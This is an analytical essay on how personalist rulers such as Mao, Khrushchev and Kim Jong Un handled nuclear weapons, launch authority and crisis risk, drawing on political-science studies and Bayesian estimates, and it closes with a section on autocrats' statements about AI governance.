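Outsiders cannot read the minutes of Kim Jong Un's meetings, but they can roughly estimate how many weapons he has, and they know a good deal about the forces that Mao and Khrushchev built. Launch rules are also good evidence of how a leader reasons about nuclear war, if officers really follow them. A published nuclear law is weaker evidence, because it is easy to write and the government wants foreigners to read it.

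### China's small arsenal

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It then built few of them. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), the political scientists Fravel and Medeiros estimate that a decade later it had about 75 warheads and tens of aircraft bombs. By 1985 it may have had 151 warheads, roughly half of what Britain and France had. It carried out 45 nuclear tests up to 1996, less than 3 percent of the number the United States and the Soviet Union conducted.

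An enemy could have destroyed much of this force on the ground. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves and had to roll them out, stand them upright and fuel them before firing. The bombers stood in the open and were seldom on alert. China had no system to warn of incoming missiles, and its commanders relied on radios that a first strike could have knocked out. Until the early 1980s, China had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington.

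A small force deters best when an attacker has to find many separate targets. Suppose China had kept its 75 warheads at five sites, and a surprise attack had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each site. The chance of destroying everything would have been

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or about 59 percent. With the same warheads at 30 sites, it would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Adding more warheads to the original five sites would not have helped at all.

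China's no-first-use pledge proves little by itself, because in 1964 China had no missile ready to carry its bomb and attacking a superpower first would have been suicidal. But China kept the pledge after 1969, when it faced a much stronger Soviet army on its border. NATO, which expected the Soviet army to outnumber its own, planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. China had a similar reason to plan for first use, yet it did not develop plans for fighting a nuclear war.

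### Restraint, poverty or neglect?

Fravel and Medeiros give two reasons why China's strategy and forces developed so slowly. Mao and his eventual successor, Deng Xiaoping, thought nuclear weapons were for deterring nuclear attack and resisting coercion. They believed in what Fravel and Medeiros call assured retaliation, in which part of a small force would survive an attack and strike back. Neither man seems to have considered how many weapons had to survive or how much damage they had to do.

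The other reason was the disorder of the Cultural Revolution, which left the army without the experience or expertise to work out a nuclear strategy. The army began to do so only in the mid-1980s. Secrecy kept most officials from discussing the subject, and for decades nobody questioned Mao's views.

Poverty must have helped keep China's arsenal small too, since long-range missiles were expensive and hard to build. But Fravel and Medeiros point out that China had enough fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, for a larger arsenal. Its economy grew rapidly in the 1980s, yet by the early 1990s it reportedly had only four missiles that could reach Washington.

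Mao's restraint explains the size of China's arsenal fairly well. He told Edgar Snow in 1965 that China did not want many bombs, and his spending matched his words. But restraint does not explain why the force was so vulnerable, because a ruler who relies on a few surviving weapons has more reason than most to make sure that some survive and that somebody knows when to fire them. Neglect is a better explanation, as suggested by Lin Biao's order during the 1969 alert, which included a missile that was not yet in service.

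Mao caused much of the neglect himself by starting the Cultural Revolution, so it is difficult to separate the effects of his beliefs from those of the disorder. Deng's rule provides a partial test, because he shared Mao's view of nuclear weapons but restored order in the army. The army then developed a doctrine, still limited to retaliation, and the arsenal stayed small. Mao's beliefs therefore probably limited the number of weapons, while the disorder delayed the planning.

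Inferring a ruler's beliefs from his arsenal risks circular reasoning. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons, argued in 2007 that China's leaders thought deterrence was easy to achieve. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this belief from the small force it was supposed to explain. They use memoirs, chronologies and military textbooks instead, though they admit such sources are still scarce.

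China has since stopped keeping its arsenal small. It had about 600 warheads by 2025, according to most outside estimates, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

Khrushchev also thought that a few nuclear weapons would deter an attack, and he acted on that belief even though it did him some political harm. On 14 January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that he would cut the armed forces from 3.6 million men to 2.4 million. He had already cut them by more than two million since 1955. He argued that firepower now mattered more than the number of soldiers, and that missiles had made much of the air force and navy obsolete. About a quarter of a million officers stood to lose their careers.

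The dozen or so intercontinental missiles he then had were R-7s, the type of rocket that had launched Sputnik. Each could carry a warhead of about 3 megatons, some 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But they took hours to prepare and stood on a handful of exposed launch pads. Crews could not keep them ready to fire for long because their liquid oxygen boiled away.

Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, asked him why he boasted about missiles the Soviet Union did not have. Khrushchev reportedly said that what mattered was that the Americans believed in them. His General Staff estimated that it would take three hundred missiles to destroy the United States, but this did not trouble him much, because he could deter an attack with fewer. An American president who thought that even one R-7 might hit New York had a strong reason not to attack.

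Khrushchev had other reasons to discharge soldiers. Few Soviet children had been born during the Second World War, so factories and farms were short of young workers, and he wanted to spend more on housing and consumer goods. Technical problems also kept the missile force small. In October 1960 the prototype of the R-7's successor exploded on its launch pad, killing dozens, including the commander of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. Even so, Khrushchev would hardly have discharged more than a million men if he had expected to fight a major war soon.

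Khrushchev suspended the troop cut in July 1961, during the dispute over Berlin, after roughly half of the men had gone, and he never finished it. His small missile force might have been enough to deter an attack on the Soviet Union. But he was also trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin, so he needed them to think he might start a war, which was harder once they knew how few missiles he had.

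Mao and Khrushchev held similar views about how many weapons a country needs, but Mao expected less of his weapons. Brezhnev's government departed from Khrushchev's view and built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by about 1970, while Mao's thinking guided Chinese policy long after he died.

### North Korea's nuclear laws

According to Han, North Korea had an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons as of July 2026 and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. It has revised its rules for using them several times, each time giving itself more freedom. Kurata's *Formation and Evolution of Kim Jong Un's "Nuclear Doctrine"* traces the early changes. On 3 October 2006, six days before its first test, the foreign ministry promised never to use nuclear weapons first. By January 2016 the promise applied only while hostile forces did not "encroach upon its sovereignty".

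The 2022 law went much further. It allows nuclear use if an attack on important strategic targets seems to be "on the horizon", or if North Korea needs to take the initiative in a war (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists an imminent attack on the nuclear command among the other conditions. China made its pledge when it had hardly any weapons and kept it as its arsenal grew, but North Korea abandoned its own once it had weapons it could use, which suggests that the pledge never constrained North Korea.

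The rules on who may launch have changed too. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026, and South Korea released a copy in May. The North Korean website Naenara published the full text on 10 November, as Reddy reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (2026). According to Cole, a South Korean newspaper judged that the published text matches the version Seoul had obtained.

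The quotations below from the 2013 law come from Cheon's *DPRK's NC3 System* (2019), and those from the 2022 law come from Davenport and the Russian news agency TASS. Quotations from the constitution come from an unofficial translation, North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* (2026).

| Subject | Law of April 2013 | Law of September 2022 | Constitution of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
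| Command | Use only "by the final command of the Highest Commander" | Nuclear forces "shall obey the monolithic command" of Kim's office | The chairman of the State Affairs Commission holds "command authority over the state nuclear forces" |
| Delegation | No clause | No explicit clause, though a new command body assists Kim | The chairman "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body |
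| Attack on the leadership | No clause | "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" | No clause in the articles on defence or on Kim's office |

Kim Jong Un holds all the titles in the first row, so his personal command has not changed. The 2022 clause on retaliation calls for a strike, following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. In May 2026, newspapers reported automatic retaliation as if it were a new constitutional rule, but the wording they quoted, for example in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, is almost identical to the 2022 law.

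Analysts disagree about whether delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) says the amendment is North Korea's first mention of it. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the amendment probably just makes public an arrangement that has existed for years, and says the 2022 law already included it. The published wording supports the Institute, since that law ordered a strike but named only Kim as able to authorise one. But 38 North may well be right about the secret plans, which would need to name someone else.

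The fear of assassination is easier to date. In 2016 South Korea's defence ministry described a plan to strike the North's leaders if the North attacked, and American and South Korean forces have simulated such strikes in joint exercises. Lankov told The News that the "wake-up call" was the American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership. Kim had already been expressing fear for his life in print since 2022, though those attacks may have encouraged North Korea to stress retaliation again.

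None of these texts binds Kim. Davenport doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would stop him from changing the policy. She notes that the 2022 law forbids the transfer of nuclear technology to other countries, though North Korea has assisted such transfers in the past. The constitution gives Kim a veto over laws, and 38 North reports that parliament can no longer remove him.

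### Why sole authority is dangerous for a ruler

A ruler who fears a coup has good reason to keep launch authority to himself, because an officer with a missile, a warhead and permission to fire could threaten his own government as well as the enemy. Khrushchev and Mao both limited their commanders' power to use nuclear weapons. Moscow refused to let General Pliev use them in Cuba without permission, and Lin Biao insisted in 1969 that only Mao could approve a launch. Cheon infers from the 2013 law that Kim Jong Un did not fully trust his commanders, many of whom he had purged or replaced.

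The safest arrangement for such a ruler is to keep the warheads away from the missiles, so that a mutinous general with missiles would have no warheads to mount on them. Cheon describes a theory that a unit under the party's military committee guards North Korea's warheads. If Kim decided to use them, a special unit would take them to the missile troops and mount them, and Kim would then give the final order to fire.

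But this arrangement makes killing the ruler more attractive to his enemies. If nobody else can give the order, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing one man or cutting his communications. The weapons would survive, but nobody would have the legal authority to launch them, and perhaps nobody would be physically able to. An American president also holds sole authority to launch, but the law names a successor if he dies. Kim has no public successor, and naming one might create a rival.

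There are several ways to reduce this danger, and each increases the risk of a nuclear war that nobody intended.

The ruler can plan to fire before his enemies reach him, which keeps authority in his hands but leaves him very little time to check a warning. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean analyst Lee Sangkyu, notes that North Korea's early-warning system is weak. An exercise that brought bombers close to Pyongyang could look like the start of an attack. Kim would also have to send his warheads out early, and Cheon lists accidents, ambush and seizure among the dangers on the road. The Americans might see the convoys by satellite and take them for preparations to strike first.

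Or he can choose predelegation and let subordinates fire under stated conditions. This makes killing him less useful, because others could still retaliate. It also increases the number of people who could start a war by misreading a radar screen or a broken telephone line. Suppose ten officers had this authority during a crisis, and each had a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake. The chance that at least one would do so is

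1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10 percent. The real figures are unknown, and a rule that two officers must agree would lower the risk. But such a rule would also make it easier for an attacker to prevent retaliation, since killing either officer would be enough.

The ruler can also promise that retaliation will be automatic. APLN compares the 2022 clause to Perimeter, a Soviet system that could send launch orders to the surviving missiles after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Lee thinks North Korea will try to build something similar in the long term, but that reading the clause as predelegation goes too far. By contrast, the analyst Ankit Panda suggests in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that a senior official might be assigned to authorise a strike if Kim is killed. Most accounts of Perimeter say that officers in a bunker had to approve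 the launch, so "automatic" may describe only a standing order.

A machine or an officer with such an order has to decide whether the leader is dead, and silence is poor evidence. Suppose that in a tense week there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills the leadership, and that such an attack would certainly cut communications. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of losing contact for some other reason, such as a power failure or jamming. If the line goes dead, the probability that the leaders have been attacked is

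0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

A launch based on silence alone would be a mistake about five times out of six. More sensors would help, but an attack might destroy them too.

Kim may be trying to avoid the worst of these risks by delegating only in a crisis. Cheon reports that Ham, a South Korean scholar, predicted in 2009 that North Korea might delegate once it had enough weapons and feared a first strike, but not in peacetime. The word "may" in the constitution leaves Kim free to wait. But officers would then receive the authority when they were most frightened and their information was worst. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegation in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. Kim would also have to recognise the danger before a strike killed him, and the same strike could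 kill the members of the command body if they were in his bunker.

Kim also has a reason to bluff. If the Americans believe that others can retaliate without him, he gets much of the protection of delegation even if he never gives anyone the codes. The Institute for the Study of War says it is not clear whether he would delegate. His officers may not know either. An attacker who assumed he was bluffing might be able to disarm North Korea, but would start a nuclear war if the assumption was wrong.

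The problem becomes harder as North Korea spreads its weapons across more trucks, ships and submarines. Mobile weapons are harder to destroy, but their crews are harder to contact, and Cheon reports that the army relied mostly on telephones, radio and couriers. He argues that nuclear weapons at sea would be of little use to Kim unless he delegated launch authority or chose the target and time before a vessel left port. If he chose them in advance, the order would be very difficult to cancel.

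## Whether personalist rule explains the risks taken

Mao ordered the shelling of Jinmen almost alone, Khrushchev issued his first Berlin ultimatum with hardly any advice, and nobody in Pyongyang can overrule Kim Jong Un. This freedom may explain the risks they took, but all of these rulers also faced more powerful enemies, and governments with much stronger institutions made nuclear threats in these years too. Political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of personalist rule by comparing large numbers of countries.

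### Who seeks the bomb

Way and Weeks recorded whether each country was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009, dropping countries once they had the bomb. They used two lists of dates because scholars disagree about when some programmes began and ended. In the 2012 draft of their article, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years on one list and 7 percent on the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 percent for all other regimes.

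This gap could have other causes, such as a dangerous neighbourhood, which might produce both strongmen and bomb programmes. Way and Weeks therefore adjust for the number of countries that border each state, which a ruler can't easily change. Their main models leave out each country's record of military disputes because personalist rulers start more of them. Adjusting for a consequence of personalist rule would distort the estimate of its effect, just as comparing only people in the same occupation would distort an estimate of education's effect on earnings. After these adjustments, the lowest estimate in the main models still puts the odds that a personalist regime is pursuing the bomb at about five times those of other regimes.

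Some of that difference may come from incompetence. Libya sought the bomb for 33 years without getting it, and each of those years counts as a year of pursuit. When Way and Weeks look only at whether a country starts a programme in a given year, personalist regimes are about 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as others to do so. This is the better figure for judging what rulers want, but it is based on only 15 or 17 programme starts, and some of the estimates barely meet the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Other dictatorships did not differ significantly from democracies.

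Way and Weeks think personalist rulers want the bomb mainly for their own safety. A ruler who fears a coup can't safely build a strong army, but a nuclear programme is run by scientists, who are unlikely to overthrow him. He also has no powerful colleagues to object to the cost. A ruler with these motives might be cautious, and might want the bomb because he is afraid of war.

### Former rebels

Mao and Kim Il Sung were both guerrillas before they led governments. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, argue that having been a rebel makes leaders more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, and counted anyone who had tried to overthrow a government before taking office as a former rebel. In their main model, a former rebel who has just taken office has about a 25 percent annual chance of pursuing the bomb, compared with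 4 percent for a similar new leader without that past. The model puts the chance highest at the start of a leader's time in office.

The explanation is that rebels learn how easily governments fall, distrust allies' promises of protection, and get used to taking risks that pay off. This describes Mao fairly well. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that in 1958 he complained to colleagues that other countries would not take China seriously until it had a bomb. His victory in the civil war had also given him confidence in the use of force. But the category of rebels is broad enough to include Charles de Gaulle and David Ben-Gurion, who led democracies, and even Jawaharlal Nehru, who never took up arms.

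Fuhrmann and Horowitz also ran a model that included both rebel experience and personalist rule. Rebel experience multiplied the odds of pursuing the bomb by about seven, and personalist rule by a little under three, though the second result could plausibly be due to chance. The model also adjusts for alliances and treaties, which rulers partly choose, so it may misstate both effects. Still, some of the apparent effect of unchecked power may come from the kind of man who gains it.

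The Kims fit the rebel theory only in part. Fuhrmann and Horowitz find that rebels who want the bomb usually start pursuing it early in office, but they date Kim Il Sung's pursuit from 1980, more than thirty years after he took power. His son continued the programme although he had never been a rebel. Fuhrmann (2015) gives a leader's past enough weight to suggest that Ukraine would have been much less likely to return its Soviet weapons to Russia in the 1990s if a former rebel had been in charge, though nobody can test that.

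### Who starts conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks examined which governments were most likely to be the first to threaten or use force against another state. Personalist regimes started more conflicts than civilian dictatorships in which party elites could hold the leader to account, and those civilian dictatorships were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks argues that personalist regimes start more conflicts partly because little restrains their leaders and partly because the men who become personalist rulers tend to be unusually willing to use force.

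Her point about the men themselves overlaps with the theory about rebels. Horowitz studied more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and found that former rebels, and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat, were among the most likely to start disputes and wars. Other researchers find that military dictatorships use force more readily than civilian ones. By that measure, Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims belonged to the safer group, since they all led civilian party states.

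Personalist rule also affects how countries behave when they could build a bomb but have not. A country has latent nuclear capability if it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, even in a laboratory. Between 1945 and 2000, this capability raised the predicted chance that one country would start a dispute with a given other country in a given year from about 0.015 percent to 0.021 percent. The increase was larger for more personalist regimes, but it was statistically significant only for those that scored above about two-thirds on the personalism index, and only by a lenient standard. Personalist regimes were also more likely to have the capability, with a predicted chance of about 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for other regimes.

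None of this research measures willingness to risk nuclear war. Way and Weeks drop countries from their sample when they get the bomb, so their data on North Korea end in 2006, before Kim Jong Un came to power. A country with latent capability has no bomb by definition. The studies of conflict do include nuclear powers, but they count a dispute as started when one side first threatens or uses force. By that rule, a few shots across a border and the Cuban missile crisis count as one dispute each. A ruler could start many small disputes and still be very careful about the large ones, as Mao tried to be at Jinmen.

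### Eisenhower, Kennedy and Nixon

In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the American military had planned to use nuclear weapons early, and Eisenhower overruled it. The generals' advice could have made a weaker president more dangerous. But Eisenhower himself had told reporters in 1955, during the previous crisis over Taiwan, that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

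By the end of 1959 Eisenhower had also approved instructions that allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies if they could not reach the president. Khrushchev and Mao kept that power to themselves. A president who has no reason to fear a coup takes less personal risk in delegating it.

When Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. He kept the discovery secret for six days while about a dozen men argued over what to do, and by the end he had chosen a blockade. The Presidium took four days to approve the deployment in May, but there is no sign that its members argued in a similar way about how the United States would respond. This difference in debate probably mattered, since the air strike Kennedy first favoured would have killed Soviet soldiers.

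On 27 October, however, Kennedy was more cautious than most of his advisers. He wanted to trade away the American missiles in Turkey, and they objected. That night he secretly promised to remove those missiles, and he told only a few advisers. Elections and Congress did not clearly push him towards caution either. According to his brother Robert's memoir, the two agreed that he would have been impeached if he had not acted against the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

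Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to the cryptographer Martin Hellman. His estimate is not really comparable with Khrushchev's five percent, because Khrushchev was arguing for a policy in advance and Kennedy was looking back on a crisis he had not planned. But if Kennedy believed anything like this at the time, an elected president insisted that the missiles be removed while thinking war was quite likely.

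Nixon's secret alert of October 1969 is harder to excuse. Starting on 13 October, American nuclear forces around the world raised their readiness, and late in the month B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice. He hoped Moscow would think he might do something drastic in Vietnam and would press the North Vietnamese to make concessions, but it gave him no visible help. Some historians have suggested he also meant to discourage a Soviet attack on China. The public knew nothing about the alert, and most of the officers who carried out the orders did not know its purpose.

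Nixon had accepted some risk of an accident or a misunderstanding for a bargaining tactic, and neither Congress nor the courts had any chance to stop him. The United States government was thoroughly institutionalized, but its institutions mainly constrained laws, budgets and appointments, and had much less control over what a president did with the armed forces in a given week.

An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, without the agreement of Congress or the defense secretary. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether an order was illegal. In August 1974, shortly before Nixon resigned over Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal authority to do this. An American president is about as free as Kim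 Jong Un to order a launch, though the president faces elections and possible removal afterwards.

### Brezhnev and his colleagues

In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted at nuclear strikes on China through diplomats, the radio and a journalist with KGB connections. Yet it was under collective leadership, which Weeks considers the most peaceful kind of dictatorship. Leonid Brezhnev led the party, but Alexei Kosygin ran the government, and neither could do as he pleased.

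The ambush at Zhenbao had provoked the Soviet leaders, and Gerson finds no evidence that they seriously considered a nuclear attack. Much like Khrushchev over Berlin, they made a threat they did not intend to carry out. The threat frightened China into negotiating, but also into putting its missile force on alert, which the Soviet leaders had surely not wanted.

Collective rule may restrain individual leaders, but it made the crisis more dangerous in one way, because outsiders can find it hard to tell which leader to believe. After Kosygin's talks with Zhou Enlai, the Chinese were not sure that Kosygin spoke for the Soviet government. They would not have had that doubt about an offer from Stalin.

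Lin Biao's alert of 18 October came in the first week of Nixon's. For a few days, two nuclear powers were at raised readiness because of the Soviet Union, which the United States wanted to impress and China feared. Of the three governments, only China's was a personalist dictatorship.

### What survival proves

None of these crises ended in nuclear war, which might suggest that the leaders were more careful than they seemed. If six of the most serious crises (Jinmen in 1958, Berlin, Cuba, the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, and Korea in 1994 and 2017) each carried an independent probability *p* of nuclear war, the chance that all six would end without one is (1 − *p*)⁶.

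Bayes's theorem shows how much a peaceful record should change someone's mind. It multiplies each hypothesis's initial weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, uses the theorem to estimate the chance of nuclear war and points out that it works even when there is little evidence. The table applies it to someone who initially thinks risks of 1, 5 and 20 percent per crisis are equally likely. Figures are rounded.

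| Risk of nuclear war per crisis | Chance of six peaceful endings | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 94 percent | 33 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 percent | 74 percent | 33 percent | 38 percent |
| 20 percent | 26 percent | 33 percent | 14 percent |

This person's average estimate of the risk falls from about 8.7 percent per crisis to about 5.1 percent. That is a real drop, but the remaining risk would still be appalling. By the usual 95 percent standard, six peaceful endings rule out only a risk above about 39 percent per crisis. Ruling out a 5 percent risk would take 59 peaceful endings. The peaceful record therefore rules out very little, although it counts against the view that war was nearly certain each time.

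Some scholars doubt that such calculations mean anything. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes a dispute between Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, and Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes. Podvig said that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency and derive a probability from it. Baum replied that this was an objection to probabilities based on the frequency of past events, and that people can still hold a subjective probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Baum seems right, but his answer leaves open what the starting probabilities should be, and a person who began with more weight on 20 percent would also end with more weight there.

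Survivorship bias also makes the risk harder to estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people cannot infer that planet-destroying events are rare from the Earth's survival, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. The blogger Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, thinks that 62 years without nuclear war should still lower estimates of the annual risk a little. Dynomight compares this to juggling chainsaws. A few months without an accident is some evidence that the hobby is safe, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking it isn't.

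For most of these crises, Dynomight has the better argument. Tegmark and Bostrom were writing about events that would leave no observers. A nuclear war in 1958 or 1962 would have killed a vast number of people, but many others would have lived to write about it, so the absence of such a war is evidence, though weak.

The details of each crisis are more informative than the number of crises. Hellman illustrates this with a coin that has landed on tails 66 times in a row, where heads would mean nuclear war. The coin is probably weighted towards tails if it fell flat every time, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads is more likely than the run of tails suggests. He thinks it clearly teetered in 1962. Researchers have collected 60 incidents since 1945 that might have led to nuclear war, though many were false alarms unrelated to any risk a dictator took.

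Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not show that personalist rule caused it. In each of the six crises, a ruler with wide personal power faced a more institutionalized government, usually the American one. Either side, or both, may deserve credit for a peaceful ending. If Khrushchev was reckless and Kennedy was careful, the record would look the same as if both had been moderately careful.

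### Too few cases

The clearest examples of unchecked rulers with nuclear weapons of their own are Stalin in his last years, Mao after 1964, Kim Jong Il after 2006 and Kim Jong Un. Together they account for about 36 years of nuclear-armed rule. If any nuclear power had a 5 percent chance of a serious nuclear crisis in a given year, whoever ruled it, 36 years would include about two crisis years on average. Luck alone would produce four or more about one time in ten. Researchers would therefore need many more years of evidence to be confident that personalist rulers were twice as dangerous.

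Military weakness, rather than personalist rule, could explain the risks. A country that would lose a conventional war has more reason to make its enemy fear a nuclear one. In 1999, a year after testing nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir and fought India in the mountains near Kargil. Pakistan was weaker than India and had an elected prime minister. Accounts differ on how much the army told him beforehand, but either way the operation was not a single dictator's decision.

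Ideology is another possible explanation. Mao and Khrushchev had learned from Lenin that war between capitalist states brings revolution, and Kim Il Sung had grown up in the same movement. Saddam Hussein had no such background, but he ran Iraq as a personal dictatorship. In 1991 his forces fired about 40 missiles at Israel, which had nuclear weapons, though he did not put chemical warheads on them. His case suggests that personalist rulers can run such risks without Marxism, but may stop short of the most dangerous step.

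Deng Xiaoping shared Mao's official ideology but had more constraints on his power. In February 1979 he invaded Vietnam, which had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union three months earlier. He kept the war short and put troops on alert along the Soviet border. The gamble resembled Mao's in 1958 and 1969, including in its limited aims, so China's position or its leaders' shared experience may matter more than how freely one man ruled.

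The archives also distort the comparison. Many American records are now public, which makes the risks American presidents took easier to find. Nixon's alert remained secret for decades, and a similar Chinese or North Korean alert might still be secret.

Finally, Mao and the Kims are a poor sample of what unchecked rulers usually do, because they attract study partly for the alarming things they said and did. Historians write less about rulers who did little, or about the times when a ruler known for taking risks chose not to. Stalin was as unchecked as any ruler of the century, but when he closed the roads and railways during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, he did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

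### How much to blame on personalist rule

Comparing one country at different times avoids some of these problems, since geography and ideology stay roughly the same. The Soviet record partly supports blaming personalist rule. Khrushchev's ultimatums and the deployment in Cuba came after he had defeated his rivals in 1957, and the collective leadership that replaced him never tried anything like Cuba. But it also had less need to, because by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. And the Soviet threats over Suez in 1956 came before Khrushchev's victory.

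North Korea is evidence against the idea that personalist rule explains the risks taken. Kim Il Sung took his greatest risk in June 1950, when he invaded the South while he still shared power with rival factions. His wish to invade did not come from unchecked power of his own, though one could say that an unchecked ruler approved the war, because Kim needed Stalin's permission.

Stronger colleagues might have reduced the risk in some of these crises but not in others. Mikoyan saw the dangers of Khrushchev's plans in 1958 and again in 1962. He asked what would happen if the Americans found the missiles, and a Presidium able to insist on an answer might well have refused to send them. At Jinmen, though, some of Mao's colleagues wanted to invade the island, and a more powerful committee could have made the crisis worse. In the autumn of 1969 Mao had a sober report from four marshals, but the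 other leaders seem to have been as frightened as he was.

The psychology of decision-making supports a limited version of the case against personalist rule. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) argues that common errors, such as overconfidence and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long and difficult a project will be), combine with new technology and the spread of personalist regimes to make deterrence more likely to fail. Anadyr shows both errors clearly. Presidents are overconfident too, but their subordinates usually run less risk by telling them so. In other work, McDermott stresses that leaders differ in how well they control their anger when humiliated or provoked. Eisenhower and Nixon, for example, behaved very differently as president.

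Personalist rule probably did make it easier for these men to start dangerous crises and harder for anyone to correct their mistakes, though Khrushchev took the largest gamble even though he was the only one whose colleagues could remove him. It is reasonably well established that personalist rulers are more likely to seek the bomb, starting programmes at perhaps two or three times the usual rate. They are probably also more likely to start conflicts because of how they rule, though part of this effect may come from the violent careers that bring such men to power. How much personalist rule adds to the chance of nuclear war is unknown, and the evidence doesn't show that unchecked rulers are any more willing than elected ones to die in such a war.

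## What today's autocrats say and do about AI danger

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un all command nuclear weapons and are putting AI into their armed forces. None of them is known to have faced an AI crisis comparable to Berlin or Cuba, so nobody has seen one of them choose between gambling with AI and backing down. The evidence is what they say, the rules they impose on developers at home, and the weapons they buy. As with nuclear weapons, choices that require a sacrifice, such as rules that hold back a country's own developers, are better evidence than speeches.

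Putin and Kim fit the definition of personalist rule fairly easily, but scholars disagree about Xi. In 2018, when Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms, the political scientist Susan Shirk described his government as a return to personalistic rule. Xi has since taken a third term as party leader and purged many of his generals, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior officer. But Kerry Brown, another scholar of Chinese politics, has argued that Xi's power comes mostly from the party and serves its aims. The dispute matters here because many Chinese statements on AI come from ministries or the premier, and it is hard to tell how closely they match Xi's views.

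### Xi's warnings

Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for keeping AI under human control and stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing it. It also objected to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, but neither country was thought to be about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Xi gave up little by agreeing, since a ruler who wants to decide on nuclear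 use himself has no reason to let a computer do it. Two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse a broader declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul.

Xi spoke about AI to his colleagues at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, he said AI brought unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges. He wanted laws, ethical guidelines and a system to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". But the summary does not identify the risks, and much of it concerns how China can make its own chips and basic software. We don't know what the other members said.

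In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the proposal at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn. The organization might reduce the danger from AI. It would also give China more influence over the rules and help it win friends in poorer countries.

Beijing is more suspicious of warnings that come from Americans. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried American companies. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may regard loss of control as a real danger that is mostly an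 American problem for now.

### The exchanges with Trump, 2026

From the start, the American and Chinese governments have described their talks on AI differently. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would draw up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, without giving details, that the purpose was for AI to contribute more to human civilization and common welfare (Domino Theory, *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

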